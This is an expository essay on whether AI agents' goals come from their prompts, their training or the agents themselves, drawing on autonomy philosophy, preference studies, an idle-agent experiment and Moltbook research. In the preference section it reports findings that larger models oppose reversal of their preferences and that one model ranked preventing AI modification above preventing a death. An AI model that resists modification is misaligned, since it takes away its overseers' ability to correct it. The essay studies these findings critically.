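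These percentages come from one creative task and shouldn't be applied to coding. Haase and colleagues also note that their "model" includes the provider's default settings and system prompts. Comparisons of agents have the same problem. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) asked both agents the same open-ended questions in five projects, three times each. The agents differ in both model and harness, so the comparison can't show which one caused a difference in their choices.

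Refusals can also be mistaken for consistency, since a model that refused ten times would show no variation in its answers. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation across repeated runs, wordings and models separately, and treats it as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

The test also can't detect what all the models have in common. The four agents in *Precedent or Intent?* shared the same coding preferences, so comparing them would have shown no variation, even though the prompt hadn't determined their choices. A full test would have to vary the material in the project as well.

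### An inert network playing a role

Defenders of premise 1 can start from the fact that a language model does nothing between calls. Barandiaran and Almendros describe it as "fully driven by the prompt" and compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide him. Without a prompt, the network is the same for every user, so anything particular to one run must come from the prompt, chance or the surrounding software.

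The defence becomes stronger if even the agent's character comes from text, as Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. To turn a language model into a chatbot, a developer precedes the conversation with a short text that introduces the character of a helpful assistant and usually includes some sample dialogue. The model then continues in the way that best fits that character. The user's messages can change the character as the conversation goes on, which is how some early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot got it to declare its love or make threats.

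Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object gives consistent answers and names a suitable object at the end, without having picked one at the start. If the user regenerates the last answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They argue that the chatbot's character is like the object, because many characters would fit the text so far and the model never commits to one. They write that it is "role-play all the way down", and that a chatbot acts but doesn't act for itself.

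If this argument is right, when an agent seems to insist on finishing its task, the model is continuing a text that people began, in which the character is persistent. This behavior therefore doesn't show that the model has a will of its own.

But Shanahan and colleagues also say, in the same paper, that the characters in the training data determine the role "in large part". A prompt can lead a chatbot to play a rejected lover only because its training data contains many stories with such a character. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) supports this with a method for estimating which training texts most affected a given output. When an early AI assistant played a hostile superintelligence, the most influential texts were almost all articles about the catastrophic risks of AI, which people had not written as instructions to an assistant.

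The role-play account also concerns base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how further training affects their account, and the agents people use in 2026 have all had a great deal of such training. The twenty-questions example also fits current agents less well. They note in a footnote that a chatbot could commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Many agents now write out their reasoning before they act, and later steps can depend on that text if the harness keeps it in the prompt.

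The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the comparison with acting. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes him as saying, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." The AI researcher Jack Lindsey replied that the same model will write John F. Kennedy's lines if given a transcript in which Kennedy is speaking, and that it would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy. This is a good objection to drawing too sharp a line between the assistant and other characters. It gives less support to premise 1, because someone has to put Kennedy into the text, whereas developers train a model to answer as an assistant even when the prompt doesn't describe one.

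Chalmers also answers the point about inert networks. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposes that a user talks to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, with something like beliefs and desires, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. This entity would outlast each call to the model because the harness keeps the conversation and sends it back. The proposal changes what counts as the agent, but that agent would still do nothing until something called the model again.

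### Dispositions that no prompt wrote

The network does nothing until something starts it, but this doesn't show that the prompt specifies what follows. Water starts a dry seed growing without determining whether it becomes a bean or a tomato plant. Premise 1 isn't supported by the network being the same in every run either. The network can still affect the output, as one can see by replacing it with a different network and keeping the same prompt.

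Yang and colleagues kept their prompts the same and changed the model. When they moved from OpenAI's May 2024 version of GPT-4o to the August version, the answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim, on average across prompts that didn't ask for this. In their wider tests, models met unstated requirements at least 98% of the time in 41% of cases. They did best on format, such as starting with a summary, and Yang and colleagues attribute this to the later stages of training. They did much worse on requirements that apply only in special circumstances, such as a warning about bad weather.

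*Machine individuality* (2026) found a subtler kind of disposition by having language models rate words on 14 scales, including how concrete a word is and how strongly it is associated with one gender. Each model still showed its own consistent patterns after the study subtracted what the models agreed on and each model's general tendency to give high or low ratings. No prompt had described these patterns. It is unclear whether they affect what an agent does, since rating words is very different from repairing software.

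*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that only give examples of it. Both kinds activated some of the same components inside the network, whose outputs amounted to a description of the task. How strongly a prompt activated these components helped explain how well the model performed. So a prompt seems to work at least partly by activating components that formed during training, although which task the network performs still depends on the prompt.

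Defenders could widen premise 1 to include training, since people choose the data and the rewards, but then it would no longer be a claim about prompts. A developer who rewards clear answers hasn't told the agent to replace the library, and may not have foreseen that it would. The dispute over premise 2 is partly about whether a goal from training belongs to the agent or to its developer.

### What is left of premise 1

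Read as a claim about specification, premise 1 is false because a prompt doesn't specify everything. People can specify a lot in a prompt, and someone who knows which choices matter can often settle them in one sentence. The rest of the run depends on training, the harness, what the agent finds and some chance. The prompt leaves little open when it asks for a translation of one sentence, but a great deal when it says "add a database".

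Whether a prompt confines an agent depends on what "prompt" means. In the technical sense, the prompt is everything the network receives, so it does confine the network. But the user writes only part of that text, as in the invoicing repair, and the rest can redirect the run despite what the user typed.

The claim about starting is the best supported. Every run by the agents described so far traces back to a person who wrote a request, set a timer or installed the harness, although the claim must be read generously to cover cases like Flux, which another agent set up. This human origin is probably what Millière and Buckner mean by "ultimately grounded", and it is enough for their modest conclusion if pure autonomy requires an agent to start without anyone else.

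But knowing that an agent's actions trace back to a prompt reveals little about what those actions are. Everything a restaurant serves traces back to somebody's decision to open it, but nobody could work out tonight's soup from that decision. For the argument to succeed, premise 2 would have to rule out autonomy just because someone else started the agent, however little they determined about what it did next.

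## Whether goals given by others can be an agent's own

The programmer in the invoicing example also works towards goals that came from other people. The shop's owner pays her to keep the invoices correct, tax law determines what a correct invoice is, and she may dislike untidy code because of a former teacher. According to Premise 2, nothing that originates in someone else's instruction is autonomous. If that is true, most of what employees and soldiers do at work isn't autonomous, and neither was her request to the agent.

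A derived goal is one that someone else gave a system by instruction, design or training. Many human goals are derived in this sense, since parents and schools instil them. Others, such as finding food or company, come from evolution, so they aren't derived, but people didn't choose them.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that the programmer took the job for her own reasons, can quit, and follows the instruction only because she accepts it. Theories of self-government, or acting on one's own goals, are attempts to explain what about her makes that acceptance her own.

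### What could make a goal one's own

Immanuel Kant argues in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that the will is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts. In one of his examples, someone who tells the truth to protect her reputation does not act autonomously, because the rule she follows binds her only as long as she cares about her reputation. Someone who would tell the truth even if lying brought her no disgrace does act autonomously, because she acts on a principle that she could will everyone to follow and that her own reason recognises as binding.

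Kant's standard doesn't rule out obeying orders. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he wrote that an officer on duty must obey, but must also be free to publish criticism of how the army is run. Presumably the officer can obey autonomously if he judges for himself that he ought to. But acting on a desire that comes from inside is not enough for autonomy. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant compared that sort of freedom to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning once someone has wound it up. An agent on a heartbeat timer is quite like a turnspit, but someone who eats lunch because she is hungry isn't exercising autonomy by this standard either.

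Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) sets a standard that ordinary desires can meet. People want some of their desires, and not others, to move them to act. Frankfurt imagines two addicts with the same craving. One doesn't want the craving to move him, so he acts against his own will when he takes the drug. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires moves him. A third addict is glad to be moved by his craving, which makes it his own even though he couldn't have resisted it. Frankfurt later added that it doesn't matter what caused a person to identify with a desire. The programmer's dislike of untidy code is therefore hers if she wants to be moved by it, whatever her teacher did.

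But someone may endorse a desire only because her upbringing made it impossible to question. John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) therefore adds conditions about the past. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if three things are true:

- The person didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had.
- Her lack of resistance isn't due to something that prevents reflection.
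- Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

On one account of autonomy, a desire can be a person's own even if she didn't choose it. A love of music that a woman got from her parents counts as her own if she could look back on how they instilled it and not object.

### Implanting a value and teaching it

Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) makes a similar point with an example about two philosophers. Ann works very hard because of values she has developed over many years. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers who secretly replace her values with copies of Ann's. When Beth next reflects on her life, she wholeheartedly endorses her new devotion to work. Frankfurt's account gives no reason to treat the two women differently, but Mele thinks Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not.

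His explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her with values she can't get rid of. Ann may be unable to get rid of hers too, but she acquired them by using those capacities. This suggests a difference between implanting a value and teaching it. Teaching works through the pupil's judgment, so she can ask for reasons, think of a counterexample and perhaps change her mind years later. This distinction is harder to apply to young children, whose parents teach them to share long before they have much judgment.

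Derk Pereboom's four-case argument, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), makes it harder to draw the line. Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He endorses his desire to kill her, and he would have acted differently if he had had strong enough reasons to. Only the origin of his selfish reasoning varies:

1. Neuroscientists control his brain directly and produce his reasoning as he goes along.
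2. Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
3. His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to prevent it.
4. He grew up normally, in a world where earlier physical causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom argues that Plum isn't to blame in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ enough to make him blameworthy in one but not the other. Pereboom concludes that Plum isn't to blame in the fourth case either. The argument concerns moral responsibility, but the same reasoning can be applied to whether Plum's goal is his own. Some philosophers respond by looking for a relevant difference between the cases, which Mele's idea of bypassing would provide. Others, such as Michael McKenna, argue that if ordinary people are responsible and the cases don't differ in a way that matters, then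 perhaps a manipulated Plum is responsible too.

Implanting values and teaching them are therefore probably two ends of a scale. Whether a value is the learner's own seems to depend on how far she could examine it when she acquired it, and whether she can still reject it.

### A prompt, a trained tendency and a sub-goal

The agent that repaired the invoices had goals from three sources. The programmer prompted it to repair the program. Training had made it likely to prefer consistent code. During the run, it formed the sub-goal of making invoices and refunds agree.

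Training resembles what the brainwashers did to Beth. It makes some outputs more likely without first letting the model consider the value. Even if the training text includes good reasons for the value, training works whether or not the model could have found a flaw in them.

But Beth had values before the dean interfered, whereas before the first stage of training there is no agent whose judgment could be bypassed. In a closer case, from Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006), a goddess assembles a human embryo so that the resulting man will perform a particular act thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether that act is really his.

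Later training is more like Beth's case, since the network already has tendencies by then. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a language model simulate a citizens' assembly, with profiles drawn from United States census data, and trained a small open model to share the assembly's preferences. The small model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on questions held back from training. If the small model already had values of its own, the researchers overwrote some of them, much as the dean's brainwashers overwrote Beth's.

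A prompt, by contrast, presents its goal openly. The model can use whatever ability it has to assess the request before responding, and agents do sometimes ask questions or refuse. By Mele's standard, a prompt is probably the least objectionable way to give an agent a goal, which is a problem for arguments that deny agents autonomy because of their prompts.

A sub-goal comes from the agent's own activity, but it serves a goal the agent already had. Chai and Railton discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and came up with novel moves. Its developers found that it played better as they removed human input, but they had still given it the goal of winning at chess.

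The table applies the four accounts to the invoicing repair. Its entries are interpretations, since none of the four philosophers was writing about language models.

| What makes a goal one's own | Repair the program (prompt) | Prefer consistent code (training) | Make invoices and refunds agree (sub-goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a principle because reason recognises it as binding (Kant) | Fails if the agent acts only because of the request | Fails, since a tendency is like an inclination | Fails, since it is a means to a given end |
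| Wanting this desire to be the one that moves you (Frankfurt) | Cannot yet be checked: a model can write that it does, but the words may have no effect | Cannot yet be checked, for the same reason | Cannot yet be checked |
| Not resisting, on reflection, how it developed (Christman) | Partly checkable, because its origin is in the prompt | Cannot yet be checked, because training also shaped any answer the model gives | Partly checkable, if the written reasoning is accurate |
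| Not acquiring it in a way that bypasses your own control (Mele) | Met, if the model can really assess and refuse requests | Probably fails for later training; unclear for the first stage | Met during the run, but the tendencies behind it came from training |

Kant's condition is hard to check in people as well. He admitted that experience can never show with certainty that someone acted purely from duty, because a hidden selfish motive is always possible.

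### Whether models have stable preferences

Frankfurt, Christman and Mele all assume that an agent has fairly settled desires. A model whose preferences changed with every rewording of a question would have very little to endorse or disown.

The best-known evidence that models do have settled preferences comes from Mazeika and colleagues. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times each, and then fitted a score, or utility, to each outcome. The probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

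P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose poverty reduction has an average utility of 1, the kayak has 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose poverty reduction about 84% of the time. If scores like these predict choices that the researchers didn't use to fit them, the model's preferences are coherent.

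Larger models had more coherent preferences. The largest ones preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the triples sampled, compared with 25% for random preferences. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

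Mazeika and colleagues also looked at something close to Frankfurt's desires about desires. They included outcomes in which the model's own preferences would later be reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strong preferences, though the researchers add that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

They tested whether changing the prompt changed the results, using GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Utilities stayed much the same across seven languages, typing errors, different phrasings of the question, different labels for the options and long stretches of unrelated software text. But in every version, the models had to pick one of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in eleven countries, with and without a neutral option. GPT-4o again favoured some countries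 when it had to choose, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when it could.

This casts doubt on the ten-to-one figure as a measure of what GPT-4o values, but it doesn't prove the model is impartial. Training may have taught it to choose the neutral answer to such questions, just as a biased employer may say he has no preference. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings instead of fitting utilities, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) similarly found that asking a moral question in several ways reveals inconsistencies that a single phrasing would miss.

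*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger test, with five models and 50 outcomes, that placed the choices inside tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The overall order barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But on average 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For the typical pair of outcomes, the exchange rate in one context was about 2.5 times the rate in another.

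Preferences about being changed also depended on context. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing modification of an AI above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. A preference that appears mainly in school essays is weak evidence of a settled will. The model may have chosen what suited the essay, and Trhlik and colleagues say they can't separate a change in its preferences from a change in its guess about what the user expects. People also write different things for a teacher and for Reddit, but we usually assume they have a view that doesn't depend on the audience.

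Even stable preferences might not affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, which predicted about 94% of held-back choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was on offer. If the preferences worked as motives, the models should have written better when the sponsor offered an outcome they had ranked highly.

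Entries that models wrote for a preferred outcome beat entries they wrote for a dispreferred one 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving a thousand lives made no measurable difference. The models could do better work, since adding an explicit appeal to do well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

The models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful than when there was no sponsor, so they weren't simply ignoring the offer as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman chose harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The experiment measured only writing quality and did not include the most advanced models. Within those limits, it supports the view that agents mostly carry out requests, since an instruction changed how well the models wrote and their own stated preferences did not.

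Prompts can also override a model's choices directly. In *Right vs. Right* (2024), models chose between two defensible values, then chose again with a preference for the opposite value added to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched in 83% of cases and GPT-4o in 71%. How easily a prompt can do this depends on how the model was trained, so one model can be much easier to sway than another that gives the same answers. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared models that reached similar preferences through different stages of training. The preferences from the first stage largely determined how well a model held to its answers when a prompt cited a source for the opposite view or ordered it to change sides.

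Stability and coherence don't establish ownership, since Beth's new values had both. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that several models made largely coherent choices between risky options. The researchers then trained an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, and it applied that attitude accurately to choices it had never seen.

### A standard that excludes machines but not people

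If a goal is an agent's own only when nothing outside the agent is its ultimate source, no trained system could have goals of its own. But Galen Strawson argued in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) that no person could meet a similar standard. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, a person would have to be responsible for her character. She would have to have chosen it based on earlier values, which she would also have to have chosen, and so on without end.

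Suppose instead that an agent's goals are its own if it endorses them, as Frankfurt thought. People can meet that condition, but a machine might too. It would need consistent preferences about its own preferences, and these would have to affect what it does. The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study already had something like these consistent preferences. The evidence so far doesn't show that they affect what a model does, but a developer could presumably train a model so that they do.

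Pereboom would accept the strict standard and its consequences for people. Premise 2 would then be true, but it would no longer support the claim that agents are merely extensions of their users, because the programmer's goals would also fail the standard. Anyone who thinks that people have goals of their own but present-day agents don't has to find a difference other than having derived goals.

One candidate is the power others have over the agent. The shop's owner can give the programmer new instructions, but he can't rewrite her values the way a developer can rewrite a model's. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could. By that standard, AI agents are unfree. But an enslaved person's hopes are still her own, so being in someone's power doesn't determine whether one's goals are one's own.

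Another possible requirement is that the agent has something at stake. The programmer can stop caring about invoices and still care about her rent, her health and her friends, and the job matters to her partly because of them. If an AI agent's task is cancelled, it may have nothing left to care about. Barandiaran and Almendros make a related argument that language models have no goals of their own because they do not maintain themselves as living things do. Such stakes explain why the programmer accepts her employer's goals, but they are less convincing as a requirement for every goal. A dying woman who arranges her daughter's education has nothing to gain from it, yet the goal is fully her own. One could reply that only a creature that has had something to lose can come to care about anything, but this nearly assumes what the argument was supposed to show.

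The ability to revise one's goals is the most promising candidate for what makes them one's own. People start with goals they didn't choose, but some later leave the religion or profession their parents picked. People also learn how to revise goals from others, so this standard makes ownership a matter of degree. A person who has examined a goal and kept it owns it more fully than one who has never thought about it.

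It also allows for machines to have goals of their own. An agent that can edit its own operating instructions, like those Shapira and colleagues tested, can keep a changed goal from one run to the next. A researcher could give such an agent a goal, let it come across a good reason to abandon that goal, and see whether it adopted a new one and still held to it a month later under different prompts. She would also need to know that training hadn't rewarded that particular change, which might require the developer's help. If the agent passed, the fact that a person wrote its first prompt would no longer be a good reason to deny that the new goal was its own.

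## What agents do when nobody gives them a task

Taking away an agent's task is one way to find out how much of its behaviour comes from that task. Szeider (2025) did this with six language models in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* and recorded what they wrote.

### Ten cycles without a task

When the model outputs a final message, Szeider's harness calls it again straight away instead of stopping, and the agent receives that message as a private note in the next cycle. The agent can save and search notes in a memory that lasts across cycles, and it can send messages to the operator, who normally writes only in reply. It has no other tools, so it can't run programs or change anything outside the experiment.

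The system prompt has the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want" where a task would normally go. It also describes the agent as autonomous and "designed for continuous exploration", states that all activity must come from the agent, and ends with "Enjoy!"

Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| Model | Carried out projects | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about itself |
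|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent chose to study how ants find food. Some route-finding algorithms imitate ants by marking good routes with an artificial scent, and the agent proposed marking bad routes with a "negative" scent as well. It worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a simulation. Since it couldn't run the simulation, it went through the steps in text and found four mistakes.

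As an experiment, a Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its notes about itself instead, then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action. An Opus agent began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after every plank is replaced, and asked what made it the same agent from one cycle to the next.

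Three of the six models showed the same pattern in every run. If the pattern had nothing to do with the model, shuffling the 18 results at random would produce three or more such models only about 1% of the time. Combining the two inward-looking patterns, which are not sharply distinct, makes five of the six models consistent. But each model had only three runs, and Szeider defined the patterns from the same runs he sorted. He also used settings that allowed little randomness in choosing each token, which tends to make repeated runs more alike, though Grok, whose setting allowed the least randomness, varied the most.

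Sonnet and Opus agents sent the human operator about eight messages per run, while o3 agents averaged fewer than one. The Opus agent started its exchanges with the operator, but the operator's replies changed their direction. When the agent connected its situation to a theorem in mathematical logic, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned to scientific theories instead. Later the operator remarked that their exchange could not be an infinite game "since I'm mortal", and the agent spent the end of the run on how limits create meaning.

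None of the agents asked for more abilities. None tried to keep running after the session either, though their tools gave them little opportunity to do so. Szeider thinks the most plausible explanation for all three patterns is training on human-written text, not self-awareness.

### Is "do what you want" still a task?

The prompt mentions exploring twice, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that as an assignment. The role-play account suggests that a model told it is an autonomous agent may also write what such an agent would say in a story. The agents also couldn't stop, because the harness called the model again whatever it had written. All 18 runs used the same prompt, so the experiment can't show how much of the similarity between them came from the prompt's wording.

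The prompt's wording probably matters quite a lot. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested readily asked for instructions, but they had owners and email accounts to look after. Szeider's prompt told the agents not to expect instructions from anyone.

But the shared prompt can't explain why GPT-5 carried out projects while Opus philosophised. The prompt didn't mention ants or ships. "Do what you want" is therefore a task that leaves almost everything open, and what the agents did with it depended largely on their training. Szeider's results are good evidence that a prompt doesn't specify everything an agent does, but weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own, because a stable tendency isn't necessarily the agent's own.

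### Moltbook

A few months later, in late January 2026, Moltbook opened as a version of the discussion site Reddit for AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that over 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours. Thousands of them seemed to have no particular job. Some posts discussed the agents' own consciousness, announced a religion called Crustafarianism or declared humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread quickly, and Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

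Reasons for doubt soon emerged. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and its records showed that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered agents. Only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented in the data behind *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). Li also cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that people could post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

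Even when an agent did write a post, its owner may have told it what to write. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files describing an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and concludes that the agent is more like a "programmable persona" than an independent actor. It adds that some owners probably specify much less than others. Readers can't see these files, so they can't tell whether an agent that founded a religion was told to.

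### Telling agents apart by their timing

Li tried to get around this problem by looking at when agents post. Moltbook's standard instructions tell agents to check the site at most once every four hours. An agent that only runs on its heartbeat should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person can prompt an agent at any moment. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV):

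CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose two agents each make six posts, which leaves five gaps, measured here in hours.

| Agent (invented) | Gaps | Average | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 17, 1 | 4 | 6.5 | 1.63 |

Both agents post every four hours on average, but only A does so regularly. Dividing by the average lets us compare an agent that posts hourly with one that posts daily. Li classified agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

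The data covered 55,932 agents during the site's first two weeks. Only 9,838 of them had posted the five times Li required. Of these, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and 29.9% fell in between.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six themes that had attracted attention, and measured how much each theme's share of posts fell after a shutdown in early February.

| Theme | Timing of the first agent | Fall after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
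|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook's own instructions |
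| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the themes came from a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Li could classify the first agent for only four themes, and regular agents were uncommon. Four agents picked at random from those Li classified would include no regular agents about half the time.

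The first agent to mention a theme may also have contributed little to its popularity. Li searched for keywords, including "awareness" and "existence" for the theme of consciousness. The earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considers it the kind of sophisticated text a person would compose carefully, but language models write such text easily.

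The declines after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. Three of the themes that Li attributes to people declined less than talk of "my human" did, but Li explains the drop in "my human" by a disruption to the site's automatic suggestions. Any of these themes might also have faded because the novelty wore off.

### What timing can't show

An agent that acts at regular intervals may be following detailed orders. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set their own agents to run on Moltbook every 20 minutes and follow the same seven steps each time. An owner who writes "promote my religion" in an agent's files and leaves the heartbeat on could also get a very low CoV.

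Moltbook's comments are a more extreme case. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of all comments in the early data, nearly all of them on a single day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to coordinated scripts. The comments didn't affect the CoV, which Li calculated from posts alone, but they show that activity can be almost completely automatic without anyone considering it a sign of machine autonomy.

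*Autoreflection* (2026), in a reply to Li, points out that irregular timing doesn't prove a human author either. An agent may wake early because another agent mentioned it, or miss a turn because someone closed the laptop it runs on. It may also wake on time and decide not to post.

A simple calculation shows how much that last possibility matters. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours and each time has the same probability p of posting. In the long run, its CoV is

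CoV = √(1 − p)

If an agent posts every time it wakes, its CoV is 0. If it posts one time in four, its CoV is 0.87, so Li's method puts it in the middle group even though nobody has interfered with it. If its owner also switches the laptop off every weekend, its CoV can exceed 1. An agent has to post more than three quarters of the times it wakes to be classed as autonomous, so the method is more likely to give that label to agents that post whether or not they have anything to say.

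A person can also interrupt an agent's regular schedule without telling it what to write. Shapira and colleagues report that their users sometimes triggered a heartbeat by hand, for example with a message to "check email".

Li checked whether timing was associated with content, looking for promotional language, signs that an agent was completing an assigned task, and forced talk about being an AI. The association was not significant, at 0.04 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one). Li argues that timing and content are separate matters, because an owner can schedule advertisements or prompt an agent at odd hours to write something thoughtful. That may well be true, but then researchers can't use timing to tell who decided that an agent should write about religion or consciousness. A direct test would need agents whose prompts the researchers know, and Li acknowledges having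 had none.

### What the shutdown adds

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. Moltbook went offline on 31 January because of the open database and returned on 3 February. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, but the times given in the paper are about 68 hours apart. The site had reset every agent's login, so a person had to reconnect each one. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall by the count Li uses here.

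This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on guessing who wrote what. Agents that returned quickly presumably had attentive owners, and most of these agents had irregular timing, so irregular timing does seem to go with human attention. But someone who reconnects an agent doesn't necessarily write its posts, and the regular agents needed someone to reconnect them too.

The paper is inconsistent about this last point. Li writes in one place that the regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the problem, and in another that they needed no reconnecting and resumed before people returned. Li uses the second account to explain why 47.9% of active agents looked regular between 3 and 6 February. That figure may be inflated, since Li also found that agents look more regular over short periods. Li finished the study in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns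 that errors may remain.

Other studies also suggest that both people and machines were involved. According to *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026), *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that people often triggered the posts. Laptops that owners open in the morning and close at night could also produce these peaks. Comments often came too fast for people to have written them. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that half of the posts that received comments got their first within 55 seconds.

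*Autoreflection* examines three early agents and finds patterns of activity that no person could plausibly have kept up. Their comments also included accurate descriptions of the agents' own software and reasoning based on those descriptions. This is evidence that machines wrote the comments, though their owners could still have asked the agents to write about being machines.

### Whether the agents influenced one another

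Even if people had started every agent, the agents might have changed one another in ways no owner had planned. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026; neither Li wrote the timing study) tested for such changes. The researchers divided each agent's posts into successive groups, of ten for example, and compared the groups using a program that represents a text's meaning as numbers. If votes influenced an agent, its next group of posts should have been more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones. The measured shift was about zero, and the results looked the same when the votes were shuffled at random. Commenting on another agent's post didn't make an agent's later posts more like it either. The researchers suggest that how an agent's posts change over time depends on its model or initial prompt.

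In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite, that agents "respond strongly to social rewards". Of 9,214 agents, 71% moved further from their stated persona after their most popular post. But agents drifted from their personas over time anyway, and the study had no shuffled comparison to show what would have happened without the votes. They also found that the most popular agents wrote about 60% of their posts after their greatest success. An agent that succeeded early, while the site was new and busy, would have written most of its posts afterwards in any case. The study with the shuffled comparison is more convincing on the effect of votes.

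Feng and colleagues have better evidence that agents react to what they read. On 9 February, automatic messages for trading a digital token made up 96% of all posts. Agents in unrelated communities posted about these messages, and about a third of their posts about them were complaints, such as one about a feed full of computer code. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because an agent can respond to what is in its prompt without changing how it writes later.

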